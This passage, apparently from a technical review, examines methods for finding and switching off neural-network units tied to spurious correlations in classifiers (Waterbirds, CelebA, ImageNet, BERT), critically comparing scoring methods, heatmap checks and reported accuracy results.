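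With only 50 images, though, about 1% of unrelated features would have a correlation above 0.33 by chance. The method also always selects 1% of features, so it finds some "shortcut" features even in a network that has none. On Waterbirds, the number of labels mattered more for AlexNet, an older image network, than for ResNet-50. After the team switched off the selected features, worst-group accuracy in AlexNet was 41.2% with 25 images per group and 50.3% with 200. In ResNet-50, it was 83.3% with 25 and 83.6% with 200.

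Selecting the features with the highest correlations also causes a problem on Waterbirds, where both values of the spurious attribute are visible. If water has the label 1, features that respond to forests have negative correlations, so they are not selected and stay in place. Selecting by absolute correlation would include them. This problem is less likely with a bandage, because the absence of a bandage is less likely to have its own feature.

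### Measuring the effect on the output

A unit may be very active on the relevant inputs without affecting the output. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) compared a score based on activation with one based on influence, in four versions of the language model BERT. They collected 1,018 stereotypes about groups defined by age, religion, nationality and six other characteristics. Each stereotype links a group to a claim, such as the claim that young people have a poor work ethic. For each one, another language model wrote ten sentences that express the claim but leave the group blank, and BERT had to fill in the blank.

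Their main score uses integrated gradients. It raises a unit's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up how much each step changes the probability of the stereotyped group:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(\alpha a_i)$ is the probability that BERT fills in the stereotyped group when the unit's activation is a fraction $\alpha$ of its actual value. If all other units stay fixed, the total equals the drop in probability from setting the unit to zero. In an image classifier's linear head, the same calculation for a class score gives $w_{c,i}\,a_i$, the unit's contribution to that score. The simpler baseline uses the activation itself as the score.

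For each stereotype, the team selected the units with the highest scores across the ten sentences. The table shows how many units each score selected on average, and how many of these units two stereotypes shared.

| Model | Attribution: units per stereotype | Attribution: shared | Activation: units per stereotype | Activation: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 2.49 | 0.28 | 41.47 | 23.45 |
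| BERT base, uncased | 2.05 | 0.34 | 54.58 | 28.95 |
| BERT large, cased | 1.88 | 0.28 | 88.41 | 36.76 |
| BERT large, uncased | 1.28 | 0.08 | 5.42 | 5.00 |

The overlap between the units selected for different stereotypes is more informative than the number of units. In the large uncased model, activation selected about five units per stereotype, and they were almost the same five each time. Those units are probably active on most sentences, regardless of topic. Two stereotypes seldom shared units selected by attribution, as one would expect if those units were related to the particular stereotype.

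Voria and colleagues conclude that BERT stores stereotypes in small, distinct sets of units. The low counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they depend on the cut-off for selecting a unit. A few units may stand out while hundreds of others have small effects that add up to more. The counts also rose with further training. Attribution selected 1.9 units per stereotype in the original large cased model, and between 2.0 and 4.9 in versions trained on five software-engineering tasks.

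Gradients can also measure influence on a group as a whole. Li and colleagues select units by estimating how much removing each unit would change the gap between two groups' average outputs. They multiply the unit's weights by the gradient of the gap and square the result, so they do not need to remove the units one at a time.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by You, Dai and colleagues (2025), looks for units that matter to the minority groups in Waterbirds. The authors considered the channels in all the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, not only the 2,048 that feed the head. For each group, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each unit's weights and selected the one, two or three units with the largest gradients. They also tried selecting the units with the largest weights, which requires no group labels and gives the same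 units for every group. The two criteria partly agreed, since many of the units with the very largest gradients were also in the top 5% by weight size.

Setting these few units to zero changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. You et al. call these units critical neurons and argue that they memorise minority images, partly because test accuracy changed much less.

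Another possible explanation for the difference between the groups is that many minority images lie close to the boundary between the classes, where almost any damage to the network can change the answer. Before any units were removed, the network correctly classified 97% to 98% of the majority training images, but only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land. A network that had memorised the minority images would do better than that. Setting randomly chosen units with equally large weights to zero would test this explanation.

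Units that are critical to a minority group need not respond to the spurious attribute. Classifying a waterbird on land correctly depends on units that respond to the bird's shape, so damaging those units would also reduce the group's accuracy. The gradient identifies the units to which a group's loss is sensitive, but not what those units respond to.

### What each score needs and how it fails

Most of these scores judge units one at a time, which causes problems if an attribute is spread across several units. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that this may happen, and that one unit may also respond to several unrelated things. To find medical images with artefacts such as band-aids or rulers, they prefer a weighted sum of all the units. A sum can separate two groups much better than any single unit. Suppose ten units each separate the groups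 by half a standard deviation, with independent noise. Each unit has an AUC of 0.64 and would not stand out, but their sum has an AUC of 0.87.

Sparse autoencoders do not always represent an attribute with a single feature either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts on two kinds of autoencoder, ReLU and Top-K. With ReLU features, a combination of several features matched 13 of the concepts better than any single feature did. Top-K autoencoders keep only the most active features for each input, and a single Top-K feature was the best match overall for 12 of the concepts. The results of a selection method that scores features separately, like the one by Ahsan and colleagues, may therefore depend on the type of autoencoder.

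The table compares the scores. "Errors" means that the score needs a record of which predictions were wrong, which requires class labels.

| Score | What it needs | What it finds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median difference (Zheng and colleagues) | Errors | Units that are typically more active on misclassified images | Can miss an attribute behind fewer than half of the errors; flags core units of similar classes |
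| Tarantula, Ochiai and D* (Eniser and colleagues) | Errors and an activity threshold | Units that are active more often on misclassified images | Results depend on the threshold and formula; Tarantula favours rarely active units, D* frequently active ones |
| Failure tree (Singla and colleagues) | Errors and, usually, a second network | Activation ranges, alone or combined, in which errors are common | Mixes core and spurious causes; the inspected network may have no matching unit |
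| Within-class difference in means (Li and colleagues) | Class and attribute labels | Units that respond to the attribute or to something that accompanies it | Does not show whether the head uses the unit |
| AUC within a class | Class and attribute labels | Units that separate images with and without the attribute | Ignores the size of the effect; unreliable with very small groups |
| Correlation with a shortcut label (Ahsan and colleagues) | Attribute labels on balanced groups or a single class | Autoencoder features that follow the attribute | Selects core features if the groups are unbalanced; always selects a fixed share |
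| Integrated gradients (Voria and colleagues) | Inputs that express the association, and the output to explain | Units that raise the probability of that output | The number of units depends on the cut-off; can overlook many small effects |
| Loss gradient for a group (You and colleagues) | Class and group labels | Units to which the group's loss is sensitive | Can select core units or units that matter to the whole network |

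## Checking a flagged unit with images and heatmaps

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers look at the images that activate it and at which parts of those images cause the activation. A high spuriousness score does not provide this information.

### From a unit to a picture

The usual check has five steps.

1. Rank the images of one class by the unit's activation.
2. Look at the highest-ranking images, often only five, and ask what they have in common.
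3. For each of these images, take the unit's grid of numbers from before pooling and enlarge it to the size of the picture.
4. Colour the enlarged grid, usually with red for high values, and lay it over the picture as a heatmap.
5. Decide whether the red area falls on the object that defines the class, on another object or on the background.

In a ResNet-50 with the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has seven rows and seven columns, so each number stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The unit's activation is the mean of the 49 numbers. Suppose a picture has a lake along the bottom, and the seven cells there each have the value 7, while all the others are zero. The activation is then 49/49 = 1, and the heatmap shows a red band across the lake.

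Because pooling only takes an average, we can also calculate how much of the activation comes from each region. If the cells over a bird add up to 10 and all 49 cells add up to 50, the bird's cells supply 20% of the activation. The heatmap's colours show this share only roughly. Software often rescales them for each image, so an image that barely activates the unit can look as red as one that activates it strongly.

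Heatmaps help when the top images have several things in common. In one example from Singla and Feizi, the picture contained ground, water and sky, and the heatmap fell on the ground. In another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, so Singla and Feizi used a feature attack, which alters the pixels of a picture to raise the unit's activation. The result suggested that the unit responds to the wires.

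Feature attacks work best on networks trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them. On ordinary networks, the changes they make to an image tend to be noisy or too faint for people to see. *NeuronTune* works on ordinary networks, so a user would normally have only the top images and the heatmaps to check a unit.

### Birds and faces

Besides the three highest-scoring units for each class, Zheng and colleagues examined the three lowest-scoring ones.

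| Class | Highest-scoring units | Lowest-scoring units |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Mainly water backgrounds | Features of the bird and land backgrounds |
| Waterbird | Mainly land backgrounds | Features of the bird and water backgrounds |
| Non-blond | Top images all show women | Top images show both men and women |
| Blond | Slightly darker hair or backgrounds, with heatmaps mostly on the face | Slightly lighter hair or backgrounds |

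The highest-scoring bird units are as one would hope. The lowest-scoring ones are more surprising because they respond partly to backgrounds, even though Zheng and colleagues call them unbiased. This follows from the one-class formula, which gives a land detector a strongly negative score on landbirds. A low score for one class is therefore not evidence that a unit ignores the background.

Top images also need to be compared with the class as a whole. Half of the landbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on water, so if a unit doesn't respond to the background, its top five landbird images would all show water only about 3% of the time. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so the same unit's top five waterbird images would all show water 77% of the time.

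The results for faces are harder to interpret. Women make up 51% of the non-blond validation images, so an all-female top five would be just as unusual for a randomly chosen unit that ignored gender. But these units were chosen for their high scores, and a unit gets a high score by responding to something common among the non-blond people whom the network misclassifies, such as, possibly, light brown hair. By the earlier estimate, 88% of those people are women. If the top five images of a light-hair unit contained women in the same proportion, all five would show women about half the time. Zheng and colleagues took the all-female images as a sign of strong reliance on gender, which is plausible, but a preference for lighter hair might produce the same images.

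Women appear in 94% of the validation images of blond people, so the five images that most activate a unit would all show women 74% of the time even if the unit ignored gender. The misleading attribute for this class is being male, so a unit that cleanly detects gender should respond most strongly to images of men. Zheng and colleagues reported no such pattern, and concluded from the heatmaps that the units mostly represent the face, which is irrelevant to hair colour. However, gender, age, skin colour, make-up and expression all appear on the face, so a heatmap that highlights it doesn't show which of these the unit responds to. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss attributes such as gender and race for this reason.

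In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) also found face units in a CelebA classifier for blond and brown hair, but they interpreted them as a racial bias. The people in the top images appeared to be of one race and those in the lowest-ranking images of another. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues used different features from Zheng and colleagues, so both interpretations could be correct. The heatmaps would look much the same under either interpretation. Comparing the two ends of the ranking suggested race, but this leaves some doubt because lighting and hair colour can vary along with skin colour.

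### Large annotation studies

For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi chose 232 ImageNet classes on which several networks had done particularly well or badly. They took five units for each class from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and had crowd workers judge the resulting 1,160 class-unit pairs.

The workers saw the unit's five top images with heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a definition of the class and three example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each pair of class and unit. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

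The unit was spurious in 160 of the class-unit pairs (14%), spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The fourth and fifth most important units of a class were spurious more often than those ranked above them, so inspecting more units per class would probably turn up more cases.

A label based on five images is more useful if it also holds for lower-ranked images. For each of the 160 spurious pairs, Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 training images with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. They asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. For 152 pairs (95%), most workers said the heatmaps in both sets focused on the same attribute.

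Wang and colleagues extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the resulting 5,000 pairs, 630, spread across 357 classes, were spurious. They also checked whether the labels held across the 20% of each class's images with the highest activations, about 260 per class. Workers compared three panels of five images each, including one panel of the images with the lowest activations in that range. A pair passed if at least four of the five workers agreed that all three panels focused on the same attribute, and 4,763 pairs (95%) passed.

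So a few top images seem to represent the upper part of the ranking well, at least for the important units of an adversarially trained network. No one checked the other 80% of the images. Agreement between workers is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because five people who see the same misleading heatmap are likely to make the same mistake.

The labels also matter when deciding whether to suppress a unit for every class. For example, one unit responds to flowers, so it is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. Wang and colleagues found that 64% of their spurious features were core for some other class, which is further evidence against the argument Zheng and colleagues made with their blue rectangle example.

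In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked only for harmful features, those that can trigger a class even if its object is absent. They examined ten weighted combinations of units per class. For each combination, they generated a picture by starting from a plain grey image and changing the pixels to raise the combination's value. Because the starting image is blank, this method cannot simply amplify something already there, as a feature attack on a photograph can.

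A labeller marked a combination as spurious only if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class.
- The five top training images consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object.

One machine-learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, and marked 337 combinations. A second person reviewed these and kept 322, in 233 classes. This review could remove false alarms but not recover spurious features that the first labeller had missed.

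The two studies used different networks and criteria, so the lower total does not mean that ImageNet has fewer spurious features than Wang and colleagues found. For hummingbirds, a bird feeder appeared in the combinations but not among the five most important single units.

### From labels to predictions

Once people have labelled a cue as spurious, they can test whether classifiers use it. One way, used by Singla and Feizi, is to add random noise to the area that the heatmap highlights. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, whereas noise on core areas, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

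Wang and colleagues object that noisy images are unlike anything in normal use and that the results depend on the strength of the noise. Networks also differ in their general robustness to noise, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. The team instead ranked unaltered photographs within each class by the average activation of the class's spurious units. All 89 networks they tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the ten lowest-ranking validation images per class than on the ten highest. For example, an otter on land was harder to recognise than an otter in rippling water. This comparison avoids adding noise, though the photographs may differ in other ways too.

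In about 16% of the classes, the networks were less accurate on the highest-ranking images. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2% lower for the images with the strongest spurious cues. Many of those images showed most of a car, and cars have their own classes. In most of the classes, errors were associated with low activations, as in the earlier dog-collar example, so the units would probably have negative spuriousness scores for those classes.

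Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained only the spurious cue. They sorted nine million pictures by how strongly each one activated each combination, and kept those without the class object. Four networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars. In two of the pictures, a bee was sitting on the feeder, and the networks chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers selected the pictures partly because networks got them wrong, so the pictures show that the cue alone can be enough to cause the error, but not how often it does.

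### The area behind a bright spot

A red patch shows where in the final grid the unit was active, but the pixels that activated it may be elsewhere in the picture. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the area that can influence one cell grows from layer to layer. In a common version of ResNet-50, this area is 427 pixels wide by the final grid, almost twice the width of the picture.

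The pixels closest to a cell usually have the most influence, so heatmaps are still informative. But a unit might be active over a duck only if there is water around it. The heatmap would then fall on the duck, and annotators would probably label the unit core, even though it depends on the background. They could also make the opposite mistake, since a highlighted patch on the water beside a duck may depend on the duck's outline.

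Enlarging the grid also adds no detail. A wire or a beak can be much smaller than a 32-pixel patch, so a heatmap's smooth edges suggest more precision than the heatmap has.

### Images from the middle of the ranking

The images that activate a unit most may not explain a score based on medians. Suppose a unit has a median activation of 0.6 on misclassified landbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones, and its five highest activations, all above 3, are on images of boats. The difference between the medians could still come from a weak response to grey light, which affects far more of the images. To explain the score, one would have to look at images with activations around 0.3 to 0.6.

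O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) demonstrated a related problem in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, using a bias they had created. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart in black-and-white images. In about 60% of the training images, the shape was in the position matched to its class (left for squares, middle for ovals, right for hearts), compared with the third expected if position and shape were unrelated.

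They then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. But of six random images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. At this level, the bias had not reduced the network's accuracy on unbiased test images, so neither the top images nor the accuracy revealed it.

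A likely explanation is that size affects the score more than position does. The largest squares would then rank highest wherever they are, and position would make a visible difference only for images that are otherwise hard to classify. Six images is a small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues saw the same pattern with weaker and stronger biases.

They also looked at images from the middle of the ranking on CelebA. After removing those with doubtful labels, they grouped the rest by how similar their activations were in the last hidden layer. One group showed people with hair between blond and brown, and another had images with unusual features such as poor lighting. The third showed blond people with short hair or a masculine jaw, which points to the known gender bias. The same procedure on the whole dataset did not produce useful groups.

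In both cases, the ranking used the network's class scores. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden units to future work, so it is unclear how often the top images of a hidden unit conceal something similar. Looking at a few more images takes little effort, so it makes sense to check.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Anyone who inspects a unit in a classifier trained on Waterbirds already knows to look at the background, but with a new dataset, viewers have to notice the spurious cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice such cues.

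The experiment used networks trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a cue added to the images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In the normal networks used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

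Unlike the unit heatmaps above, their heatmaps showed which pixels affected a prediction. They scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal network. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A tag that stands out in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

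The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some participants learned beforehand which kinds of cue might be present. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, network using a cue | Warned, normal network | Warned, network using a cue |
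|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who did not know about the cue. That may be slightly too negative, because unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty networks one point lower than the normal ones. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so they became less sure about these networks without rejecting them. Only participants who had both a warning and a score for the suspected concept clearly rejected the faulty networks.

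Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they compare explanations from networks that use a cue with explanations from networks that do not. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain some information about the cue. However, someone with only one network cannot make this comparison and would still have to recognise the cue in the pictures.

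If a unit detects hospital tags, ranking images by its activation should put the tagged images at the top, where they are easier to notice than in explanations of individual predictions. This works only if the identification data contain tagged images. If the attribute is a blurred background instead, a viewer could still mistake it for an ordinary one.

### A checking protocol

A more reliable check would hide the score from the viewers, show them more of the ranking, and test their interpretation by changing the images.

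1. **Mix the units.** Combine flagged units with unflagged and randomly chosen ones, and put them in random order. Viewers should not know a unit's score, because someone who knows that a unit has a high score for waterbirds will look for forests.
2. **Sample the whole ranking.** For each unit, show five images from each tenth of the ranking, and a few from around the two medians that produced the score. Add a random sample from the class to show what is common in it anyway.
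3. **Write a description.** Have at least two viewers independently describe what the unit responds to, with "nothing clear" as a possible answer. They should do this once before seeing the heatmaps and again afterwards.
4. **Predict new activations.** Show pairs of new images from the same class, and ask which of the two activates the unit more, according to the description. Someone who guessed would get 27 or more of 40 pairs right only about 2% of the time.
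5. **Edit the suspected attribute.** Change it while keeping the rest of the image the same, and measure how much the activation changes.

The last step is easy with Waterbirds. If a unit seems to respond to land, we can paste the same 100 birds onto a forest and a lake and compare the activations. We also need two control edits, one that swaps in a different forest and one that swaps in a different bird but keeps the background. The table shows invented results for two units.

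| Edit | Average change, unit A | Average change, unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Lake to forest, same bird | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| One forest to another, same bird | ±0.1 | ±0.5 |
| One bird to another, same forest | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |

Unit A responds to land backgrounds in general. Unit B changes as much between two forests as between a lake and a forest, so it probably responds to something more specific, such as bamboo or shade. The same background edits can show whether a bright spot over the bird in the heatmap depends on the bird's surroundings. It does if the cells over the bird become less active when only the background changes.

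Faces are harder to edit cleanly, because an edit that makes someone look more masculine may change the jaw, make-up and hair at once. It is better to change one feature at a time, as Denton and colleagues did with hair length. If a supposed gender unit responds to longer hair but not to changes in the face, "hair length" is a better description of it.

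## What happens when flagged units are switched off

When Zheng and colleagues set the flagged units to zero and retrained the linear head, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 92.2%. About half of that gain came from retraining the head on equal numbers of each class, with no units switched off. Switching units off accounted for most of the gain on CelebA but almost none of the gain on one of the two text datasets.

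### Suppression and retraining

With the flagged units at zero, their terms drop out of every class score. The feature extractor stays frozen, so training can change only the head's weights $w_{c,i}$ and constants $b_c$. For one image with the correct label $y$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{c,i}} = (p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y])\, a_i$$

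where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the activation $a_i$ is zero, the gradient is zero too. The head therefore learns nothing from a flagged unit and has to reduce its loss using the others. The flagged units must also stay at zero at test time, since the head may still have old weights for them.

For the two image benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues retrained the head on 8,000 class-balanced batches of 128 training images. On Waterbirds, each batch has 64 waterbirds, about three of them on land. Balancing the classes makes up for the rarity of waterbirds, but 95% of each class still appears on the matching background.

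On CelebA, balancing the classes strengthens part of the spurious correlation. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, so being a woman weakly predicts non-blond hair. In a class-balanced batch, about 65% of the women are blond, compared with 11% of the men, so gender predicts blond hair for women and non-blond hair for men.

### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Zheng and colleagues used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions one of eight demographic identities.

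| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, *NeuronTune* | Average, ordinary training | Average, *NeuronTune* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 83.1 | 95.6 | 92.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 89.2 |

Average accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Some loss is expected because the background is a useful clue for most images in data with the usual correlation. Zheng and colleagues say the loss is largest when images of different classes share the spurious attribute and have similar activations.

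Whether suppression lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. The 97.3% average for ordinary training must weight each group by its share of the training set. In the test set, half of each class is on the mismatched background, and with those proportions the same network would average about 85%. Zheng and colleagues do not specify how they weighted their own 94.4% average. If they used the test set's proportions, suppression raised the average.

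The results for ordinary training are the same as those Liu and colleagues published in *Just Train Twice*, and have no standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues probably copied them. If so, these results describe different networks from the ones Zheng and colleagues repaired. Worst-group accuracy varies a lot between networks trained in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, published figures for a ResNet-50 range from 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments to 75.3% in a more recent paper discussed below.

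Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because classifiers such as ResNet-50 tend to misclassify them. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-9 and then retrained its head for one epoch with the flagged units suppressed. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 37.3%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary training and 36.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

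It is unclear how much of this improvement came from suppression, because no reported run on these data retrained the head without it. Accuracy on ImageNet-9 itself was also higher than with ordinary training (93.7% against 90.8%). Removing cues that work on ImageNet-9 would not normally raise accuracy there, so the retraining or a difference between the original networks may have contributed.

### How much suppression adds

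Zheng and colleagues ran the retraining without suppression on the four main benchmarks. They also varied the data used to score the units and to retrain the head. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Class-balanced retraining, no suppression | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
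| Suppression, units scored on training data | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| Suppression, units scored on validation data | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| Suppression, half the validation data for scoring and half for retraining | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |

Suppression added 9.5 points over class-balanced retraining alone on Waterbirds, 29.2 on CelebA, 8.7 on MultiNLI and only 0.9 on CivilComments. This comparison is a fairer measure of suppression's effect than the one with ordinary training.

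Class balancing can help a lot on CivilComments because only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and networks tend to miss examples of a rare class. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so balancing them changes very little. Yet worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 4.5 points lower after retraining than after ordinary training, which again suggests that the two figures come from different networks.

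Part of the apparent gain on CivilComments may also come from a change in how the groups are defined. Zheng and colleagues list only four groups, with all eight identities combined. Accuracy on a combined group is usually higher than on its worst member, so a network can score much better with four groups than with a separate group for each identity. The published worst-group accuracies on CivilComments for DFR, a method described below, fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues report 81.8%, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues report 70.1% in *Let Samples Speak*.

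### The choice of data

Scoring the units on training data produced much worse results. On Waterbirds, suppressing the resulting units gave 78.0%, 4.7 points below retraining with no suppression. On MultiNLI, the result was 21.4 points below. A network makes few errors on images or sentences it has already learned, so the scores depend on a handful of examples. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points on each text dataset.

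Using the validation data solves this problem, and on Waterbirds these data also help because they are split evenly between backgrounds. If the validation set instead had the training set's proportions, with 5% of each class on the mismatched background, the network would misclassify about 13 waterbirds instead of 41, at the error rates Liu and colleagues published. Fewer than a third of those 13 would be on land, compared with 88% of the 41. About two thirds of the misclassified landbirds would still be on water.

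The landbird scores would therefore probably still identify the water units, although they would be based on only about 18 errors. The waterbird scores might miss many of the land units. Zheng and colleagues could test this by discarding validation images until the proportions matched those in the training set, but they report no such experiment.

CelebA shows that an even split is not essential. Its validation set has almost the same mix of blond men and women as its training set, and suppression still gave a large improvement. But the validation set is much bigger, with about 400 misclassified blond people to score the units on.

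In the last row of the table, the head also benefits from learning from images that the feature extractor has never seen. Without suppression, retraining on half of the validation set gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.0% on CelebA, compared with 53.9% for retraining on the training set. Suppression then raised it to 87.3%, a gain of 14.3 points, which is smaller than the 19.1 points gained by changing the data.

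On Waterbirds, retraining on the validation set comes close to using group labels. Each class in that set is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so class-balanced batches contain about 25% of each group. In the linear theory, training on such data brings the spurious weight to zero without suppressing any units. The resulting 92.5% is therefore little evidence for the effect of suppression, and Zheng and colleagues do not report what the same retraining achieves without suppression.

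### Why turning units down does not work

Zheng and colleagues also tried multiplying the flagged activations by a number between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. They did this on CelebA, using half of the validation set for retraining.

| Multiplier | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (no suppression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 87.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
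| Average accuracy | 90.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

Turning the units down to 20% had no more effect than leaving them alone, because the head can compensate by increasing its weights. For any multiplier $m$ greater than zero,

$$w_{c,i}\, a_i = \frac{w_{c,i}}{m}\,(m\, a_i)$$

With $m = 0.2$, a weight five times as large restores the unit's original contribution. The head can therefore make the same predictions as before, and if those predictions minimise the training loss, retraining will tend to restore them. With $m = 0$, no weight can restore the contribution.

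Under plain gradient descent, a multiplier of $m$ makes a unit's contribution change $m^2$ times as fast, so at $m = 0.2$ it takes about 25 times as many steps to recover. A small multiplier could therefore have some effect if training stopped early or penalised large weights. In these experiments, retraining was apparently long enough for the head to recover.

Li, Liu and colleagues had more success with a related approach that learns a separate multiplier for each unit. They split each class into examples whose activations are closest to their own class's average and examples whose activations are closest to another class's average. If the background strongly affects the activations, this should separate the majority from the minority. The midpoint between the two groups' averages then approximates what the class average would be with balanced backgrounds.

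The method then learns one multiplier and one offset per unit to bring all examples of a class close to this midpoint, before retraining the head. Without group labels, it reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments.

The algebra above shows that nonzero multipliers alone cannot prevent the head from relying on the background. Li, Liu and colleagues also sample equally from the two parts of the data when they retrain, which does change what the head learns. On Waterbirds, equal sampling alone reached 86.9%, the multipliers alone 87.9%, and both together 91.4%. The multipliers may help because some are close to zero, or because about 1,000 training steps are too few for the head to compensate for them fully.

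### How many units, and would random ones do?

Zheng and colleagues do not report how many units they flagged. The number matters because the linear theory and the calculation for chance both suggest that a threshold of zero could flag most of the layer. If 90% of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units were set to zero, the head would have about 205 left. A smaller head can fit fewer accidental patterns, which might help the worst group even if the units were chosen arbitrarily.

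There was no control with random units, but the runs with units scored on training data partly substitute for one. They used the same procedure and did worse than no suppression on three of the four datasets, so suppressing an unsuitable set can do harm. They don't show whether units scored on validation data are better than random ones, and the number of flagged units may also have differed.

Li, Liu and colleagues ran a random control for their own method. On Waterbirds, they removed between 55% and 95% of the units, starting with those with the smallest multipliers. Both worst-group and average accuracy were higher than when they removed the same share at random. So the choice of units can matter even when most of the layer is removed, but this result supports choosing units by their multipliers, not by the spuriousness score.

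### Comparison with methods that use group labels

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the head. It does this on half of the validation set, using group labels to balance the groups. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to examples on which the original network has a high loss. It needs group labels only to choose the best version of the model. The worst-group accuracies below are from Zheng and colleagues.

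| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | choosing the model | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| DFR | retraining and choosing the model | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |
| *NeuronTune* | none | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| *NeuronTune*, half the validation set for retraining | none | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |

DFR and the second version of *NeuronTune* retrain on the same amount of validation data, and their results are close. The 0.3-point difference on CelebA amounts to less than one of the 180 blond men in the test set. The ranking also depends on whose DFR results one uses. Li, Liu and colleagues list DFR at 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, both higher than *NeuronTune*'s scores.

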